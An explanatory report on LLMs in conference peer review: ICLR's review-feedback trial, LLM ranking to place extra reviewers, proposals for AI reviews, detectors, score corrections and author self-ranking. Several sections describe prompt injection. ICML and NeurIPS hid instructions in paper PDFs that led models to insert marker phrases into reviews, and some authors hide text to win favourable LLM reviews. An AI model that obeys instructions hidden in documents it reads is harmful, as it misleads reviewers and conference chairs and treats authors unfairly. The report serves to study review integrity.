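In 2025, ICLR tried a tool that commented on reviews instead of judging papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) reports a randomized trial of the tool. The tool was given the paper and the review's text but not the reviewer's scores. It checked the review for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks.

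In an example from Chen and colleagues, a reviewer complained that a paper ignored several earlier studies. The tool suggested that the reviewer specify which aspects of those studies the authors should discuss or compare against.

The system ran Claude Sonnet 3.5 in five roles. Two copies drafted feedback independently, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then checked, among other things, that the feedback was constructive and didn't simply repeat the review. If it failed twice, the reviewer received nothing. Otherwise the reviewer received the feedback about an hour after submitting the review and was free to ignore it. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see it.

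Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. About one in six reviews in the feedback group received no feedback, mostly because the tool found nothing to improve.

About 27% of reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so roughly a third of the revisions after feedback would probably have happened anyway. Reviews assigned to feedback grew by 21 words on average, and control reviews by 7. The increase was 80 words among reviewers who revised after receiving feedback, but these reviewers may have been more diligent to begin with, so comparing the randomly assigned groups better measures the tool's effect.

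Authors and reviewers also wrote longer responses to each other when the reviewer had received feedback. Those reviewers were more likely to change their scores after the authors replied, which Thakkar and colleagues see as a sign of more engaged discussion. But more frequent changes don't show whether scores rose or fell, or whether they became more accurate.

The tool's design could slightly favour leniency. A reviewer might drop a mistaken criticism because the tool pointed out that the paper already answered it, but the researchers designed the tool not to suggest new objections, so it wouldn't alert the reviewer to a flaw they had missed. But the tool's requests for more detail could also lead a reviewer to build a stronger case against the paper.

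Area chairs never saw the tool's feedback, so it could affect acceptance decisions only through the reviewers' revised text, later discussion and scores. But if a reviewer wrongly believes that an important experiment is missing, the tool may help them state the mistake more precisely, which could make it more convincing to an area chair.

Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers who had received the feedback. Reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper. If that is typical, the tool probably had little direct influence on reviewers' verdicts. Fichtl and colleagues report a similar experiment in language technology, where ACL Rolling Review began a trial of a reviewer support tool called REVAS in May 2026.

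### Sending extra reviewers to borderline papers

A model could also rank papers without anyone who judges them seeing the ranking. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) note that conferences often have more reviewers than they need to meet their minimum per paper. They propose using such a ranking to give an extra reviewer to papers that are probably borderline, where one more opinion is most likely to change the outcome. People would still write all the reviews and make all the decisions.

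To find those papers before reviewing begins, an LLM reads them in pairs and picks the better one each time. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gives each paper *i* a strength *θᵢ*, chosen to fit the results as well as possible under the formula

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*θᵢ*) / (exp(*θᵢ*) + exp(*θⱼ*)).

A paper whose strength is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of their comparisons. The conference ranks the papers by strength and marks a band around the expected acceptance cutoff.

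Score inflation can't affect this ranking because the model never gives a score, but errors that the model makes repeatedly can. Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 1,000 ICLR 2025 papers, pairing them at random in each round. The ranking's AUC against the conference's decisions rose from 0.652 after 5 rounds to 0.701 after 20, but only to 0.708 after 40, so the later comparisons removed very little error.

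The researchers used the model to mark 30% of the papers as borderline, then compared them with the 30% nearest the accept/reject line according to the actual decisions and human scores. The two groups overlapped by 41%, compared with 30% expected by chance, so the model can identify borderline papers, but not very well.

They estimate the number of improved decisions, compared with assigning the extra reviews at random, as

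(*ρs* − *s*²)*N*Δ.

Here *N* is the number of papers, *s* is the share that get an extra review, and *ρ* is the overlap. Δ is how much more often one review changes the outcome for a borderline paper than for a non-borderline one, which they estimate at 0.024. For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 extra reviews, the ranking would direct 3,690 of those reviews to borderline papers, while random assignment would direct 2,700. Multiplying the difference of 990 by 0.024 gives about 24 improved decisions.

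The published confidence interval for Δ, 0.003 to 0.045, would put the figure anywhere between 3 and 45. Even that range is probably optimistic, because the formula counts every decision changed by an extra review as an improvement, when some changes would be for the worse. The researchers estimated Δ by removing one review at a time and counting how often a statistical model's predicted decision changed.

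The gain is small, but Epstein and colleagues estimate that ranking 30,000 papers would cost only $1,800 to $3,600. Reviewers would do no extra work overall, and the ranking could run while they bid on papers.

Critics of any LLM involvement worry that the model may rank some kinds of papers unfairly. Epstein and colleagues reply that such a bias would mainly affect which papers get more scrutiny, which is much less harmful than a biased score. An extra review makes a decision less dependent on luck, which tends to help good papers and hurt weak ones, so badly placed reviews wouldn't consistently help or hurt the papers that get them.

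The ranking could still leak, because an area chair who noticed that only some papers had a fourth reviewer might guess that the model had ranked them as borderline. The researchers therefore suggest assigning some of the extra reviews at random as decoys, though each decoy reduces the gain.

Conferences can also find borderline papers without an LLM by waiting for the first human reviews and then assigning more reviewers where needed. Epstein and colleagues cite an existing two-phase system that does this. It should identify borderline papers more accurately because it relies on people who have read them, but it takes longer.

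### The case for relying on AI reviews

All these rules assume that people should make the judgment. King and Worthington (2026) challenge that assumption in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They run a Harvard service that pays academics to review drafts before journal submission. They compared 134 of the service's reviews with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

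The editors' verdict is more persuasive, because an AI judge may favour AI writing, but ten pairs is a very small sample. King and Worthington also cite two comparisons at medical journals, with opposite results. Their own study measures how good a review is, and a review can give an author excellent advice and still be a poor guide to whether a journal should accept the paper.

King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews. The editor would judge a dossier containing the paper, an AI review made with the journal's official prompt, and the author's response. They acknowledge dangers, including a drift towards conventional ideas, and King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, also warns that machine evaluation could harm science, but recognises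 that it is tempting because much of the reviewing falls to overburdened early-career researchers who are almost never paid for it.

The dossier would give authors a chance to correct false criticisms, which AAAI-26 didn't offer to those rejected in its first phase. But authors have little reason to point out flaws that the AI missed, so the remaining errors would tend to favour acceptance. King and Worthington suggest that the editor could also consult a second AI review made with private prompts, but a review from the same model might well miss the same flaws.

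## How do chairs find LLM reviews and correct their scores?

Conference chairs can find some of the reviewers who break a rule on LLMs, but probably only a small share. ICML 2026 used a hidden mark in the papers to catch 795 reviews, which it deleted, while ICLR 2026 kept suspect reviews and flagged them to area chairs. Correcting the remaining scores is harder. Chairs can subtract the average amount by which LLM reviews inflate scores, but they can't reliably recover the differences between papers that received nearly the same LLM score.

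### Marked papers at ICML 2026

ICML hid an instruction in the PDF of each submitted paper, where a person normally wouldn't read it, telling models to include two particular phrases in any review they wrote. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. The organisers then searched each paper's reviews for its pair.

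A match is strong evidence that someone gave the paper to an LLM. The organisers estimated a probability of 0.0001 that even one false match would occur among all the reviews written under ICML's LLM ban. They also checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

ICML found 795 violations of the ban by 506 reviewers. As a penalty, it rejected 497 papers that the offenders had submitted, not papers they had reviewed. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that each submission needed a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", normally one of its authors, so that people who wanted reviews also wrote some. If that person broke the ban, ICML rejected the submission.

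Of the 506 reviewers with a flagged review, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the 497 rejected papers were theirs. The other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Some copies of the announcement describe all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, an error that Agarwal and colleagues corrected on 26 March.

The blog argmin calls the exercise a "sting operation" and questions whether checking about 800 reviews by hand was a good use of time. The checking seems worth the effort when the penalty is this severe, because it protected reviewers from losing a paper over a misunderstanding.

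### What the check misses

ICML's check flagged only about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM. The check had missed all of these reviewers, because the survey excluded anyone the conference had already caught.

About 63% of ICML's reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, worked under the ban. If the survey is representative, about 2,400 of them used an LLM without being caught. ICML caught 506, which would be about one user in six.

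The check misses some LLM use mainly because it detects copied text. It works best when a reviewer gives the whole PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the review form. It can't detect reviewers who only ask a model about a background concept, or who take an opinion from a model but write the review themselves. Models also sometimes ignore the instruction hidden in the PDF. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time, so the check would have missed even some reviewers who pasted in a model's answer.

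Chairs therefore learn very little from the fact that a review wasn't flagged. Suppose 20% of reviews under the ban involved an LLM and the check correctly flagged 1.5% of all reviews. Of the unflagged reviews, 18.8% would still have involved an LLM.

A flag doesn't show that the reviewer took the verdict from a model. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They punished reviewers for breaking an agreement, and some of the deleted reviews may have been sound.

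The same test flagged nearly 1,000 of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, or about 2.9%. ICML took no action on these, because the policy allowed reviewers to give a paper to a model and have it polish their text, which could have produced the phrases. Reviewers who wanted to use LLMs mostly ended up under the permissive policy, so the higher rate in that group doesn't show that the ban halved the copying.

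### The same measure at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026, which bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, also hid instructions in the papers it sent out. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections to this practice. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap built on the assumption of bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks hidden prompts may weed out some bad reviews but won't solve the bigger problems with peer review. She also thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because their failures are the ones people see.

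A more immediate danger is that reviewers will wrongly blame authors for hidden text. Auer found hidden text in a paper, assumed that its authors had planted it, and at first rejected the paper. The assumption was natural, since some authors do hide text to win favourable LLM reviews. He changed his mind only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it, in which case a measure meant to protect authors will have denied some of them a fair review.

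The organisers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss the prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention". They said they reply to any reviewer who notices the hidden text and ask the reviewer not to penalize the paper. A reviewer who doesn't contact them could still reject the paper because of the hidden text.

Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support". Several respondents to the ICML survey commended the method but argued that it was "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get past it. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published how many reviewers it caught.

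### What happened to papers with flagged reviews

ICML deleted every flagged review written under the ban, including its score. If more than half of a reviewer's reviews contained the phrases, ICML deleted all of that reviewer's reviews and removed the reviewer from the pool. This happened to 51 reviewers. ICML did not announce deleting the unflagged reviews of the other 455 reviewers, so these apparently stayed in the system. An area chair might therefore have relied on a review by someone who had copied from an LLM when reviewing another paper.

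Even if every flagged review was for a different paper, only about 3% of submissions lost a review. ICML aimed for four reviewers per paper and required at least three good reviews, so many papers could probably go ahead with their remaining reviews. If a paper had fewer than three, the area chair had to find an emergency reviewer between 13 and 23 March, before authors began responding to reviews on the 24th. As a last resort, the area chair could review the paper themselves.

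The penalties also affected papers whose reviews were fine. Agarwal and colleagues warned area chairs that reviewers who had just lost their own submissions might stop responding, which would leave one fewer person in the discussion of any paper they had reviewed legitimately. ICML doesn't appear to have reported how many deleted reviews it replaced, what scores they contained, or whether any decisions changed as a result.

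Under the permissive policy, reviews stayed in place even if a detector or the hidden phrases suggested LLM use, and ICML told area chairs to take them "at face value". Chairs could give a review less weight if it was poor or if the reviewer didn't adequately answer a reasonable reply from the authors. They could report a review to the program chairs only if there was severe evidence, such as invented citations.

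This rule is sensible for someone who can't see which policy a reviewer was following, but it can be awkward in practice. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao (2026) describes handling 16 papers, one of which ICML rejected because of a reviewer's violation, and finding the secrecy about policies "somewhat confusing". If an author complained that a review reads like ChatGPT, the area chair couldn't tell whether the reviewer had broken a rule.

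### ICLR's response to its AI-written reviews

ICLR had many more suspect reviews to deal with. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram analysed the conference's papers and reviews after a call for help on social media. Pangram's finding that 21% of the reviews were fully AI-generated caused alarm, and ICLR responded publicly in November 2025.

ICLR's rules allowed LLM use if reviewers disclosed it, so a detector's result couldn't prove a violation. The organisers said they would use detectors only to decide which reviews to look at, and would leave area chairs to judge whether those reviews were poor. They invited authors to send a confidential message, with evidence, about any review that contained false claims or invented references. Reviewers responsible for very bad reviews could lose their own submissions.

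ICLR later reported that it ran two detectors on every review. When both classed a review as entirely LLM-generated, the organisers emailed the paper's area chair, who was to treat this as one sign of low quality, much as they would a two-sentence review. Reviewers with repeated low-quality flags will lose their place in the reviewer pool.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but the size of the reduction depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly flags 600 of 60,000 human-written reviews (1%). If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only about 6 reviews, but if the same stock phrases misled them both, the number could be close to 600.

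ICLR therefore left the suspect scores in the system and relied on area chairs to discount them. The rough calculation from the 2026 data suggests that any discount was small, with AI-generated reviews carrying about four fifths of the weight of human ones. Some area chairs may not have known which reviews were suspect. ICLR gave every paper a new area chair after the OpenReview leak, and it doesn't say whether the new chairs received the same emails. The emails also covered only reviews that both detectors flagged, which may be far fewer than Pangram's 15,899.

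In November, the organisers promised a further post about the reviewers they punished. The later account doesn't give the number of reviewers punished or the number of reviews that both detectors flagged. It confirms that flags for low quality came from area chairs, so the emails alone didn't get anyone removed.

### Comparing scores under ICML's two policies

Chairs who can't identify each LLM review can still try to find out whether LLM use is shifting scores overall. ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to one of its two policies so it could compare the two groups' scores. If the chairs found systematic differences, they would "act to compensate".

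Reviewers who prefer a ban may already be stricter, so the chairs randomized only reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. They put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy.

Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores between the two groups of reviewers on the 940 papers that had reviewers from both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.067 to 0.071 points on ICML's scale of 1 to 6.

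Chairs therefore had nothing to correct for, at least between the policies. The separate comparison of papers moved to the ban also showed no sign that the permissive policy narrowed the spread of scores. The standard deviation of papers' average scores was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, and the two distributions didn't differ significantly.

But chairs need a much more sensitive test to detect score inflation from LLM use. Pangram classified 48.2% of sampled reviews from the group under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group, so the policies changed AI involvement in only about 13 of every 100 reviews. If the policies affected scores only through AI involvement, its effect on a single review's score could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.55 points (the confidence interval divided by 0.128).

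That range includes the inflation found at ICLR. On ICML's shorter scale, inflation of that size would produce a difference of about 0.017 points between the policies. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take more than 30,000 papers with reviewers from both groups, and ICML received fewer than 25,000 papers in total.

A correction based on policy would also change the wrong reviews. Suppose AI-involved reviews were half a point too high, making the permissive group's average about 0.06 points higher than the average under the ban. If chairs subtracted 0.06 from all the permissive group's scores, its inflated reviews would still be 0.44 points too high, and its reviews written without AI would be 0.06 too low. Inflated reviews written under the ban would not be corrected at all.

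### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that could reveal more about what reviewers do with a model. As NeurIPS describes it, reviewers and authors first consent to take part. A reviewer is then randomly given one of three conditions for each paper:

| Condition | What the reviewer can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | No LLM |
| 2 | An LLM inside OpenReview, with minimal guidance |
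| 3 | The same kind of LLM, with more structured guidance on how to use it |

Each paper is randomized separately, so the same person can review one paper alone and another with the LLM. Researchers can then compare each reviewer's work with and without the LLM, which should help separate its effect from the habits of the people who choose to use one.

The system also logs everything reviewers type and all of the model's output. If a reviewer asks the model for a score, gets a 5 and submits a 5, the log will show it, which a detector can't do because it has only the finished text. Several respondents to the ICML survey had asked for the conference to provide a similar logged LLM.

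Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which ones an LLM helped with. This prevents an area chair who distrusts LLMs from marking down an assisted review before reading it. The experiment therefore can't measure how area chairs would treat a review they knew was assisted.

Other limits come from the participants. People who know that researchers will read their prompts may be more careful than usual, and those who would copy a model's verdict have little reason to volunteer. Reviewers in condition 1 could still open a chatbot in another window, which would make the conditions look more alike than they are. In conditions 2 and 3, using the model is optional, so some reviewers may ignore it.

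No results appear to be public yet. Kim and colleagues, writing in September 2026, described conference-provided tools as something NeurIPS was still exploring.

### Why subtracting the average isn't enough

If chairs knew exactly how a model scores papers, they could subtract its average inflation, but that wouldn't undo compression. In the invented example below, the model's score starts at 6 and rises by only 0.1 for each point of quality. Its scores are 1.5 points too high on average.

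| Paper's quality | Model's score | After subtracting 1.5 | After restoring the scale | Restored from a whole-number score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8 | 10 |

Subtracting 1.5 from each score corrects the average, but the worst paper's score is then 2.7 points too high and the best paper's is 2.7 too low. The gap between them is still 0.6 points when it should be 6. To restore the full gap, the chairs have to subtract 6 from each original score and divide the result by 0.1.

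That works perfectly only if the scores contain no errors. In the notation used earlier, where *λ* measures compression and *m* and *e* are the model's repeated and random errors, the restored score is

(*s* − *a*)/*λ* = *q* + (*m* + *e*)/*λ*.

With *λ* = 0.1, the division multiplies every error by ten, so an error of 0.3 points, hardly noticeable in the original score, becomes an error of 3. Rounding can be even worse. The last column shows that on a form that accepts only whole numbers, the four scores become 6, 6, 7 and 7, and restoring the scale turns them into two zeros and two tens.

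Chairs who averaged such a score with human ones would make the result less accurate. In the earlier example, the average of three human scores had a typical error of 0.87. Adding a restored score with a typical error of 3 raises that to 0.99.

A gentler correction is to stretch the scores only as far as their accuracy justifies. If the papers' quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the best prediction of quality multiplies differences between the model's scores by 2 rather than 10. The typical error is then 1.34. Ignoring the model and assuming that every paper is average would give a typical error of 1.5, so even the best use of this model's scores adds very little.

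Chairs would also need to know *a* and *λ*. They could estimate both for an official AI review by running the same model and prompt on papers with several human scores. They can't do this for a review that a person submitted with unknown help from an unknown model.

An average correction would also be inaccurate because LLM-aided reviews inflate scores mainly for weak papers. If ICLR subtracted the average gap of 0.24 from every LLM-aided score, weak papers would keep about half of their advantage and good papers would lose a quarter of a point for no reason.

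The correction would be even less fair if a few copied scores caused the whole gap. Those scores would still be far too high, and papers whose reviewers only wanted help with their English would lose points.

### Using the authors' own rankings

ICML tried a way to find unreliable scores without knowing whether an LLM was involved. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) describes how authors with several submissions could rank them from best to worst just after the deadline. If the reviewers' scores conflicted strongly with the ranking, ICML told the area chair.

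The method changes the scores as little as possible to make them agree with the author's ranking. In an example from Su and Su, four papers by one author have average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author ranks the first paper highest, then the third, the second and the fourth. In that order, the scores are 8, 4, 7 and 3, so the middle two conflict with the ranking.

The method replaces both with a shared score *r*, chosen to make

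(4 − *r*)² + (7 − *r*)²

as small as possible. The answer is their average, 5.5. The projected scores for the four papers are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3, and the second and third papers each have a discrepancy of 1.5. When several authors of a paper provide rankings, the method runs separately for each of them and averages the results.

ICML keeps the original review scores and sorts their discrepancies from the projected scores into a few categories by size. Area chairs see only the category, not whether the authors think the paper deserves a higher or lower score. They can then reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer. Hiding the direction keeps the flag from serving as a request for a higher score, although an area chair who sees unusually low scores may well guess the direction.

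Su and Su base the policy partly on a pilot at ICML 2023 with 1,342 authors and 2,592 submissions. They found that the projected scores were closer to the average of the remaining reviews than a single reviewer's score was. Papers that their authors ranked highest later received twice as many citations on average as those ranked lowest. Of 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been their author's first choice. This is a good result but less striking than it sounds, because an author with two papers would pick the more successful one half the time by chance. Authors may also promote their favourites more, which would raise citations regardless of quality.

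The flag could expose some bad LLM scores, but it may miss others. Suppose an author ranks paper A above paper B. Four reviewers give A scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, for an average of 3.5. Three reviewers give B a 3 and a fourth copies a 6 from a model, for an average of 3.75. These averages conflict with the author's ranking, but the projected score for both papers is 3.625. That is only an eighth of a point from each average, which may be too small a discrepancy to attract attention.

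The method can't detect the most common faults of LLM scores. If a model adds a point to all of an author's papers, their order stays the same and the projection doesn't remove the extra point. If it gives them all a 4, the tied scores are consistent with any ranking. The flag is better at finding a single review whose score is off by chance, whether a person or an LLM wrote it. The method also doesn't work for authors who have only one paper or decline to rank theirs.

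### Is it worth replacing a suspect review?

An area chair who suspects that a reviewer used an LLM can keep the review, drop it or replace it. How much dropping or replacing it helps depends on how the reviewer used the LLM. The table shows the typical error of a paper's average score, assuming that the paper has four reviews, that human reviewers' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that a score copied from an LLM is always 6.5.

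| Action | LLM used only for wording | Score copied, paper deserves a 3 | Score copied, paper deserves a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the review | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Drop it | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Replace it with a human review | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Replacement helps most when a weak paper has a score copied from the model. If the reviewer formed the judgment personally, the area chair uses another reviewer's time without improving accuracy. The model would have given any paper a 6.5, so the copied score is close to correct for the paper that deserves a 6 only by coincidence.

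Dropping the review without replacing it takes no extra time, but it makes the average score noisier if the suspicion was wrong. For the weak paper in this example, dropping the review improves accuracy on average only if the chance that the score was copied is above 30%. Neither ICML's hidden phrases nor a detector's result can establish whether the score was copied.

ICML's deletions removed the text of reviews as well as their scores. A deleted review may have contained the only mention of a real flaw. If the review had remained, an area chair could have checked that criticism against the paper and kept it while ignoring the score. But the deletions also prevented long, persuasive LLM-written reviews from swaying area chairs who hadn't already read them.

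A replacement also has to be better than the original review, and a hurried one could have the same problem. Emergency reviewers have days rather than weeks to read a paper, and time pressure was one of the main reasons ICML reviewers gave for using LLMs in ways they thought might be inappropriate. Area chairs at ICML 2026 invited 486 extra reviewers during the reviewing period, presumably often to cover for late reviews, and the conference put all of them under the LLM ban.
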